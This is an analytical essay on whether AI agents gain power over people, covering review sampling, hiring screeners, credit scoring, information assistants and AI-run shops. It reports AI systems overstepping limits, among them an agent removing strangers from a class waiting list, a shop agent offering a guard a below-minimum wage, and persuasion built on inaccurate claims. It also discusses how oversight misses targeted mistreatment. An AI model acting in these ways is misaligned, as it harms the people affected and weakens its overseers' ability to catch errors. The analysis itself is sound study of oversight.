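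These numbers don't measure how long people leave an agent alone. A time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's tasks also involve no back-and-forth with a human, so they can't show how often a person would need to step in.

A time horizon doesn't measure how much power an agent has over people either, because many gatekeeping decisions are short. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand repeats of a one-hour task, not as a thousand-hour task. If a person takes two minutes to decide on a repair request, an agent that decides 400 in a day does more than 13 hours of human work, but its task is two minutes long. A model with a very short time horizon could make these decisions badly for a year if nobody checked them.

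METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they did worse on tasks where success takes judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

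Deciding which tenant has the stronger claim to a plumber is more like scoring arguments than writing code that passes a test. The operator therefore needs to review the repairs agent's work more than a programmer needs to review Claude Code's, and reviewing it is harder.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart exaggerates what agents can do, even in software. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than the chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of those tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart had predicted. If he is right, people probably still have to step in often when the work is long and messy. That would not reassure Helen much, because her requests are short.

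### Four hundred decisions a day

Suppose the repairs agent serves a large agency and makes 400 decisions a day, of which 5 per cent, or 20, are wrong. The manager has time to read 40, chosen at random. He reads a tenth of the decisions, so on average he sees a tenth of the errors:

20 × (40 ÷ 400) = 2

The other 18 errors go through. On about one day in nine, the 40 decisions he reads contain no errors, and he may conclude that the agent is doing well. If the agency doubles in size and he still has time for only 40, he reads a twentieth of the decisions. He still sees two errors a day on average, so he notices no change, but the number he misses has risen from 18 to 38. This assumes that he recognises every error he reads.

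Sampling works better than this if the errors have a common cause. An agent that misreads the rule about families with small children will misread it every time. Two examples might be enough for the manager to spot the mistake and rewrite the instruction, which would fix the other 18 too. This is harder with a team of human clerks, because each may make different mistakes.

Sampling is much worse at catching a policy that targets one person. Helen makes perhaps six requests a year. If the agent delays all six, there is a 53 per cent chance that the manager reads none of them. If he does read one, he sees a tenant who waited four days for a tap, which is not unusual. To notice the pattern he would have to look up Helen's whole history, and he has no reason to do that unless she complains.

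Complaints like hers would therefore be a better check than his sample. If half of the people the agent treated wrongly objected, the manager would hear about 10 errors a day rather than 2. But a tenant who thinks complaining got her into trouble may not want to complain again, and the review would then miss the people with the most reason to fear the agent.

### When a company doubled its output

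Something like the manager's problem has happened in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure of output was the pull request, a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

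The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of them. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come just from developers cutting their work into smaller pieces.

The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

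These shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests without human review grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were about 310, and about 99 of them had none. People commented on more changes, about 65 compared with 39, but that number grew more slowly than the volume of pull requests.

He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Human reviewers were as likely to look at the AI-written changes as at the others, left about 9 per cent more comments on them and took about 20 per cent longer. Review declined because there was more to review than people had time for, not because reviewers were less careful with the AI's work.

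Less review does not seem to have let more errors through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

One explanation is that the reviews people dropped weren't catching much. Another is that the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, in which case the code may be as good as ever, but other software is now doing much of the checking. That might suit the company, but it would be less reassuring in Helen's case, where the check is meant to stop the agent from acting on its own preferences. A second agent running on the same model might share those preferences.

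He and colleagues offer a third explanation, that their measures miss the damage. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval has become lenient or automatic. Reversals show up quickly or not at all, and neither measure captures undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly.

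The merge and reversal rates suggest that the 5 per cent in the example above needn't stay fixed, since an agent that makes fewer errors needs less review. But a developer can reverse a change they dislike, and will usually learn about it when something breaks. Helen's week without heating can't be undone, and it won't appear in the agency's figures if the agency counts only completed repairs.

### Do other projects review less?

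The company was unusual, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this hardly changed over the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a small number of very active accounts. The biggest drop was among people running fleets of agents, whose review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent counting only projects that stayed active throughout.

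Other studies found more review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether people or agents had written it. Projects that did skip reviews seemed to choose by risk, merging 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that for four of the five agents, those pull requests drew more comments on average.

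These results are compatible. *3100 Opinions* gives small and large projects equal weight, and most projects produce few enough changes for someone to read them all. Less of the work is reviewed where a few people run many agents. A letting agency with thirty flats would probably resemble the typical project, while a national chain that gives all its repairs to one system would be more like the people running many agents.

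Choosing reports by risk would also prevent more harm than choosing them at random. The manager would do more good by reading every report of a gas leak and skipping the dripping taps than by reading a random 40. But the agent could still treat Helen badly over small things, because nobody would read those decisions.

### Do people still direct the work?

A person can direct an agent without reading everything it does, by choosing its goals and deciding what to do with the results. The best evidence on whether people at the leading developers work this way comes from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, summarises METR's findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and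 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but with great uncertainty.

Even so, Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI work, although there were signs that such work would soon play a bigger part. AI can evidently do a large share of a company's work while people still decide what the work is for. Outsiders can't check this account very far, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster.

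Anthropic's researchers also know their field and can usually judge what a model gives them. A manager who has let an agent handle repairs for five years may no longer know which tenants have waited longest, or how he would decide without it. He could still formally overrule the agent, but he would mostly be choosing between accepting its list and having no list.

The model's developer is in an even worse position to help Helen. A company that serves its model over the internet can cut off a customer, but a company can't recall a model it has released for anyone to download. Even a company that can step in would need to know that something was wrong. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests on its API into a single agent's session, which is why it studied tool calls one at a time. It also can't see any review that happens inside its customers' own systems. It would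 see the delay to Helen's boiler as one call to a booking tool with a date in it, while the letting agency has the records that would show it was the sixth delay in a row.

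## What do AI systems decide about people's jobs, credit and information?

Helen could get away from the repairs agent by moving house, but to do that she might need a better-paid job, a loan for the deposit, and accurate information about which flats she could rent. The letting agency has little hold over her if she can easily get all three. Otherwise she has to put up with the agency, and whoever controls the jobs, the loans or the information may have power over her too.

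Software now does much of this gatekeeping. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) uses its title as a name for computer systems used to exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Some of these systems are language-model agents, but many are older scoring models, which turn a fixed set of facts about a person into a number. A scoring model doesn't adjust its behaviour to bring about a goal, so on Pettit's account it can't dominate anyone, although the people who use it can.

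### Interviews

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent that adapts to what the applicant says. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that job applicants who talked to an AI instead of a human recruiter were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to be working there a month later. Most of the recruiting firm's staff had expected the AI to do no better than people. When given a choice, 80 per cent of applicants picked the AI.

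The voice agent can't turn anyone away, but the experiment shows that an interviewer has some power even when someone else makes the decision. People made the offers in both groups, and changing who asked the questions changed how many offers they made. Here that influence helped applicants on average. But an interviewer could also hurt an applicant's chances by asking her dull questions and moving on quickly, and a recruiter who read the transcript would see only a dull interview. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs. The jobs in the experiment were in customer service, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

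An AI interview can also reduce the number of applicants before anyone evaluates them. In one of the field experiments in *Better Together* (2025), the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of the people the employer invited completed it.

### Reading applications

Employers use language models to read applications, and applicants use them to write applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models favour their own writing, starting from 2,245 CVs that people wrote before generative AI became common. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) report in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* that the models preferred their own version of a CV to an equivalent one written by a person 67 to 82 per cent of the time. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted.

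Pagan and colleagues studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. They had eleven models each write cover letters for fifty candidates for each of ten jobs, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, using the CV alone, the letter alone, or both.

When the evaluating models saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate and evaluator. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run on a laptop for free, scored lowest, at 0.53 points below average. When the evaluators could also read the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points.

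To test whether gaps of this size would keep anyone from getting a job, the researchers gave strong candidates letters from one model and weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, weaker candidates overtook stronger ones 7.3 percentage points more often than when everyone used the same model. In a group of 25 strong candidates, about 1.8 would lose out because of the model they chose. No employer took part, and an employer with different instructions might get different results.

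The evaluators' preferences were not very stable. Letters by GPT-4o mini went from an advantage of 0.44 to a slight disadvantage once the evaluators could also see the CV. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine evaluators when it saw only letters and the least biased when it saw both documents. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the favouritism to measurable features of style, such as a letter's readability and how closely it matches the job advert. The bias looks more like a preference for a certain kind of prose than a policy towards anybody.

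Applicants still have a reason to find out what kind of letter the screener scores highly, and some can't afford the models that write one, since every evaluator marked down letters from the free models. But a human recruiter who prefers applications on good paper creates the same problem. These AI screeners make important decisions, with little sign that they are pursuing aims of their own.

### The person who signs off

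In most of these systems a person can change the outcome, at least on paper. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study based on interviews with recruiters, suggests that this can mean little in practice. Several recruiters used AI to summarise their conversations with candidates and passed the summaries to the hiring manager, seemingly with little checking. Some also used AI to design the framework for assessing candidates. The study concludes that AI has a huge influence on hiring decisions and that recruiters don't recognise it.

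A hiring manager who reads only the summary can overrule it, but she has no information that would lead her to. The problem gets worse as the volume of work grows, as it did at the software company where people reviewed a shrinking share of the code.

Applicants seem to value having a person review an AI's decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites two studies in which people thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed their case after an AI had rejected them. But whether applicants are free of the AI's power depends on how often the manager changes the result, which this finding doesn't measure.

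### Twenty employers, one screen

If one employer's software rejects an applicant, she can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the next employer uses the same software.

Suppose that 20 employers each let 20 per cent of applicants through to a human recruiter. If their screens work independently, an applicant has an 80 per cent chance of failing each one, so the chance of failing all of them is:

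0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

If 20 employers screen applicants independently and each fails 80 per cent of them, about 1 per cent of applicants fail everywhere. That share rises to 80 per cent if all 20 use one screen that gives each applicant a single verdict.

This is the usual argument against what researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think it is misleading, because a shared screen doesn't reduce the number of jobs and so can't by itself increase the number of people without one. They illustrate this with two firms that each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. If the firms share a ranking, C ends up jobless in two of the six possible rankings, the ones that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, C ends up jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also one in three.

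The same holds for the 20 employers. Suppose there are 100 applicants and each employer has one job to fill:

| | Separate screens | One shared screen |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants each employer lets through | 20 | 20 |
| Applicants nobody lets through | about 1 | 80 |
| Applicants at least one recruiter considers | about 99 | 20 |
| Jobs filled | 20 | 20 |
| Applicants left without a job | 80 | 80 |

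Hedden and Raghavan are right that the last row matters most to someone who needs a wage. They doubt that being considered by a recruiter does an applicant much good if she doesn't get the job. But republicans care about who has power over her, and the table shows that this differs greatly between separate screens and a shared one. With separate screens, nearly all the applicants reach a recruiter somewhere, and the recruiters choose among them. The shared screen lets through exactly 20 people for 20 jobs, so it determines who will work before any employer has looked at anyone.

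A shared screen is also harder to escape. An applicant whom one of 20 separate screens treats badly loses one of her 20 chances, but if all the employers share that screen, she loses every chance, and nothing she does at the next employer will help. If the screen could mistreat her deliberately, she would have good reason to fear it. The number of jobs stays the same, but another applicant's success doesn't make her less dependent on the screen.

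*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a scoring model, not a language model, on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job. The model then either recommended an applicant or didn't. About 42 per cent of applications were not recommended, and employers typically rejected those without a person reviewing them.

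Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent failed all four, compared with the roughly 3 per cent expected if verdicts were independent and failures occurred at the average rate. Of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent failed all ten, when chance would have produced almost none. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies that didn't share a single screening vendor.

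Even so, this is a long way from 80 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues also ran a random sample of 939 applicants through all 495 models they could test, and every applicant passed at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs like those similar applicants had tried, they needed about 25 applications to be almost certain of one recommendation. They would have needed 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. The vendor made it harder to go elsewhere but not impossible, largely because it trained different models for different jobs. In the 42 cases where employers at different companies shared a model, applicants got the same score from both.

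pymetrics also kept each person's results for 330 days and used them again for later applications. Somebody who played badly on a Tuesday in March could still be paying for it the next January. An older scoring model can therefore have the practical effect of a long memory without having any of the goals that would turn it into a grudge.

Screening with language models could bring the market closer to the right-hand column. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few employers have the resources to build their own systems, and that products which look different may rest on the same underlying model. But each employer can write its own instructions, and these can greatly change which candidates a model favors. Twenty employers who all typed "find the best candidates" would be more likely to make the same choices than 20 who each described the job.

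### Contesting a rejection

Hedden and Raghavan mention that a shared screen may make discrimination easier to detect, because outcomes depend on a single algorithm. The pymetrics data partly support this. American regulators may look into discrimination when one group is selected less than four-fifths as often as another. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended Black applicants about 90 per cent as often as white applicants, but the rate for Black applicants fell below four-fifths in about 11 per cent of positions, and a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Neither rejected applicants nor anyone else outside the company could have found this without the vendor's records.

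Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* describes how Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 with a disability, sent more than 100 applications to employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He began to suspect that no person was reading his applications when a rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, and he had no other evidence. He sued Workday in February 2023. ChatGPT had been out for three months, so the software he blames was almost certainly of an older kind than ChatGPT.

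Workday denies the claims. It told ITPro, for the article *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If customers nearly always follow the software's recommendation, they have control only in the limited sense that a hiring manager with only a summary to read does.

In May 2025 the court let a nationwide age claim against Workday go ahead as a joint action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this is low, and that the court treated Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". When many employers use the same screening system, the people they reject can also bring one case together.

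A ruling in June 2026 went further. As lawyers at the firm Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday had argued that it couldn't be liable under California's employment law where the employer wasn't. The court answered that a company which acts as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. ("Agent" has its legal meaning here, someone who acts on another's behalf, and the agent would be Workday itself and not its software.)

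The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. According to HR Dive, Workday also argues that the federal law against age discrimination doesn't protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people, and some appeal courts agree. A lawsuit like this may eventually make vendors more careful, but after more than three years this one hasn't given Mobley a way to change any of the decisions he complains about.

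### Discipline and dismissal

Of an employer's powers, the power to dismiss people worries republicans most, and European courts have already ruled on automated dismissals. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several drivers whom Uber had cut off from its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had been involved, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic.

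In September 2026, California passed a law restricting how employers use AI to discipline or dismiss workers. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), described the bill as a ban on relying solely on AI for these decisions. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, from July 2027 an employer that relies primarily on an automated system for such a decision must have a person corroborate the system's output. The reviewer can use the information behind the output or other evidence, such as witness interviews. The employer can't use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The worker must get a written notice that explains what happened and names a contact, and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

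Requiring evidence makes this a better check than a signature, because a manager who has to look at the personnel file might notice that the software is wrong. The law also forbids employers from using these systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them for it. If Helen's letting agency did something similar to tenants, its policy towards people who go to the council would be illegal.

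The law protects workers from decisions made by software much more than from decisions made by managers. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so a manager can dismiss someone without using an algorithm. The law also doesn't cover hiring or independent contractors. An earlier version, which the governor vetoed in 2025, covered both. Many of the drivers whose work an app directs are contractors, so the law doesn't protect them.

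### Loans

Lenders have screened borrowers with shared credit scores for decades. Credit agencies collect people's payment histories and sell the scores to banks. The scores usually come from statistical models that weigh facts such as missed payments and existing debts. Software can handle the rest of the lending process too. Upstart, an American company that assesses borrowers for banks and other lenders, reported in 2025 that it had fully automated more than 90 per cent of the loans on its platform. This figure covers only people who got a loan, so it doesn't show whether anybody looked at the rejected applications.

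There is little public evidence that lenders let language models make the final decision on loans. One reason may be that American lenders must by law be able to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. This is easier with a score that weighs known factors than with a language model, whose explanation may not match how it produced its answer. Lenders could more easily use language models as recruiters have, to summarise applications for a loan officer who formally makes the decision.

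The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the person can still contest the decision, explain their side and ask for a human to step in.

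A bank could try to get round EU limits on fully automated decisions by having an employee click "refuse". The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract.

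If a lender follows a credit score almost every time, the party that produces the score effectively decides who gets a loan, even if the lender's employee enters the decision. The judgment therefore places responsibility on that party. The case was about credit, but the reasoning seems to apply just as well to a recruiter who follows an AI's ranking. It also suggests testing other supposed human checks by looking at how often the person departs from the software's recommendation and what they looked at before agreeing with it.

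The European Union's AI Act will add further protection by classing systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its duties for these systems include human oversight and telling people that such a system is involved. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead loosened the rules, letting organisations automate most significant decisions provided that people can contest the result and have a person review it.

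These rights would help Helen if a lender refused her. She would know about the refusal, unlike a tenant who waits longer than her neighbours, and she could ask for a person to reconsider. Applying to another lender might help less than she expects, because it may buy its score from the same agency. Correcting a mistake in the agency's records would help her more than applying to more lenders.

### What people find out

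Assistants and search engines control access to information less visibly. A person who asks a question gets an answer with no notice of what it omitted, and may never find out.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google puts AI summaries above many of its search results. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits where Google showed a summary, compared with 15 per cent where it didn't. Google tends to show summaries for certain kinds of search, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. People clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1 per cent of visits with a summary, so they seldom check summaries against their sources.

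Every answer leaves something out, so choosing what someone sees is not in itself interference. But *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's line that a doorkeeper can conceal a door as well as shut it, and cites his view that interference is a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choices worse. These two remarks help to separate ordinary selection from misrepresentation.

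Suppose that Helen asks an assistant which flats she can afford near her work. There are 30, and it lists five. If it picks the five closest and tells her that there are more, she knows she can look further. If it presents the five as the whole list, she will believe that the other 25 don't exist. Whether this is interference depends on why it happened. If the assistant missed the other flats because a website was down, Helen got a bad answer through bad luck. If it dropped every landlord who doesn't pay for a listing, it concealed their flats on behalf of whoever arranged the payments. If it dropped them because it had concluded for itself that tenants like Helen cause trouble, the interference would be the assistant's own.

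These cases all look the same to Helen. She would have to compare the answer with another source to see that anything was missing, and she would need to know how the assistant chose what to include to understand why. A regulator could run the same test as for the repairs agent, by asking the same question on behalf of two people who differ in one respect and comparing the lists.

The stakes vary too. In one of Hamilton's examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that adverts on a shared screen don't spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour because of an algorithm, but keeping a ring secret isn't a basic choice, whereas finding a home, a doctor or a polling station is much closer to one.

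Assistants can also affect what people want and believe by arguing with them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But persuading someone isn't interference if it works by giving them good reasons. A friend who talks Helen out of a bad loan leaves all her options open and helps her understand them better.

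More worryingly, an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An assistant that persuades people with false claims about the consequences of their choices misrepresents their options, and Pettit would count that as interference when it is more or less intentional. A model might do this because its training rewarded persuasion, even if nobody at the company wanted it to mislead people.

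Lazar adds that an influence too small to matter to any individual can matter a great deal across a population. In his example, someone who shifts each voter by a fraction of a per cent can decide a close election. If an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users changed the mind of one user in a thousand, it would change 1.2 million minds, yet each of those people would be barely more subject to the assistant than to a newspaper. Domination is a relation to a particular person, so such aggregate power can be dangerous to a democracy without the assistant dominating anyone.

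Lazar thinks ChatGPT and Claude are "pretty clear cases" of systems that themselves exercise power over their users. On his rough test, something has power over a person if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. It is doubtful that ChatGPT and Claude meet the last condition, since OpenAI and Anthropic can retrain or withdraw them. Maas argues that ineffective regulation leaves AI systems unaccountable, and traces the resulting domination to an "innovation-friendly" approach that socio-economic structures make possible.

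An ordinary user has almost no way to contest an answer. Helen can tell the assistant that it is wrong, and it may well agree, but no law gives her a right to have a person reconsider which flats it listed. She is protected because she can ask another assistant or look in an estate agent's window in a few minutes, at hardly any cost. This protection weakens if she stops looking elsewhere, or if the second assistant uses the same listings and leaves out the same 25 flats.

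## Does any deployed agent have all four features?

Probably no deployed agent has all four features, although one comes fairly close. Since April 2026 an AI agent called Luna has run a small shop in San Francisco, where it has hired staff, arranged their shifts and recommended dismissing one of them. Luna has each feature to a small degree. Hiring software, personal assistants and the agents that work inside AI companies are each stronger than Luna in some respects, but each lacks something that Luna has.

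### Interviewers and CV screeners

Software that interviews applicants or reads their CVs clearly has gatekeeping power, often with little real review of its decisions. But it has almost nothing that could count as a lasting goal. An AI interviewer interviews each applicant once, and although pymetrics reused people's old results, it was only storing data, not pursuing a goal over time.

An applicant could face the same preferences in writing style at several companies, but these preferences aren't very stable and can change with the role a model is given. An applicant also has no reason to stay on good terms with a screener that keeps no memory of them between applications.

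### Personal assistants

A personal assistant knows a lot about its user. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and Gemini Spark connect to a person's email, financial records and other accounts, react to what they find, and contact the person without being prompted. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* gives two first-hand examples. An agent noticed that its user had given the wrong project number in an email to the local town about a permit, so it contacted the user and drafted a correction. Muse noticed that an airline credit was about to expire and, when asked, contacted the airline to request an extension.

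These agents have memory and considerable freedom to act, but they use both on behalf of the person who directs them, and that person can withdraw their access. An assistant could still gain power over its user. If people stop reading their own email because the assistant reads it first, the assistant decides which messages they find out about. The author isn't entirely sure how the agent spotted the wrong project number. That hardly matters when the correction is useful, but someone who can't tell how an assistant finds things will also struggle to tell what it leaves out.

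Assistants can also act against strangers. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, mentions an agent in Australia that got its user into a Pilates class by removing other people from the waiting list. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the booking software's interface allowed this. It was interference on Pettit's definition, because it took away an option other people had. But a place in a Pilates class is not a basic option, and the agent had no lasting power over the people on the list. The same gap in the software for a surgical waiting list would be much more serious.

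### A shopkeeper that wanted to please

Running a business requires both memory and power over other people. The best evidence on agents that run businesses comes from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, which put a Claude model named Claudius in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop's full history would have overwhelmed Claudius's context window, so it could take notes, and it later got a database of customers and orders.

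Claudius had little power over anyone. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that it had no way to make payments, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked them to become its security officer and began to negotiate a wage of $10 an hour, well below California's minimum. Claudius dropped the idea after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire people.

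Anthropic also tried putting another agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius as chief executive. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This is some evidence that one copy of a model is a poor check on another.

### Luna's shop

Andon Labs went further in 2026. It signed a three-year lease on a shop and told Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models, to open a store and make a profit. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. The Next Web reports that Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and ran the store through email, a phone line and security cameras.

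Luna also decided who would work at the store. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes about twenty interviews of five to fifteen minutes each, which Luna held by video call with its camera off. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It also manages shifts and negotiates pay, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder.

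Six days before it hired anyone, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of these late arrivals and let the rest pass. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it didn't apply its dismissal rule, because it had lost track of the handbook.

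Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its policies and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning. After a staff member told it that the employee had already received warnings and prompted it further, Luna agreed to a dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had suggested dismissing the employee in a conversation, which left the task to a human.

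Luna's own goals contributed little to this. It would apparently have kept the employee if the lab hadn't asked questions, and it would have settled for a warning without further prompting. List requires that an agent's own beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does, but in this case a person's questions made the difference both times.

### Who could overrule Luna?

Andon Labs could overrule anything Luna did. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and staff can then step in through Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the system checks whether Luna follows the lab's instructions, which doesn't guarantee that it treats the shop's employees well.

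The lab also chooses not to use most of its power, intervening only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, said the lab saw no need to intervene over the dismissal because the employee's record justified it. A rota that always gives one person the Sunday shift would usually be neither illegal nor unethical, so Luna's decision would presumably stand. Review is therefore weaker for small, everyday decisions than for dismissals.

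Andon Labs protects the employees. It is their legal employer, guarantees their pay, and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. They can also leave, and a part-time shop job in San Francisco is probably not hard to replace. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, and he was more worried that Luna was failing to make money.

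Most of these details come from Andon Labs, which gains from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. That is a reason to doubt that the shop is typical. But the lab also reports that the AI manager had to be reminded of its own rules, which a company trying to sell AI managers would be unlikely to publicise.

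A second trial went much the same way. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona obtained the permits, found suppliers, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose the baristas. According to a post that Willison (2026) quotes, it also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

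### The easygoing boss

Luna has remained lenient through changes of model. Claw Times, a small news site, named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna when the shop opened. Andon Labs said in a post quoted in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it decided on the dismissal. By July it was running Claude Fable 5. That month, Luna recorded "no issue" when an employee who had warned that they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late.

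Claudius was similar. Anthropic suspects that many of its mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If any preference in these experiments holds in every role, it may be eagerness to please. The evidence is thin, though, because all the models come from one developer and nobody varied the role while keeping everything else the same. Claude models have also been ruthless in the simulated vending tests, though different instructions may explain this.

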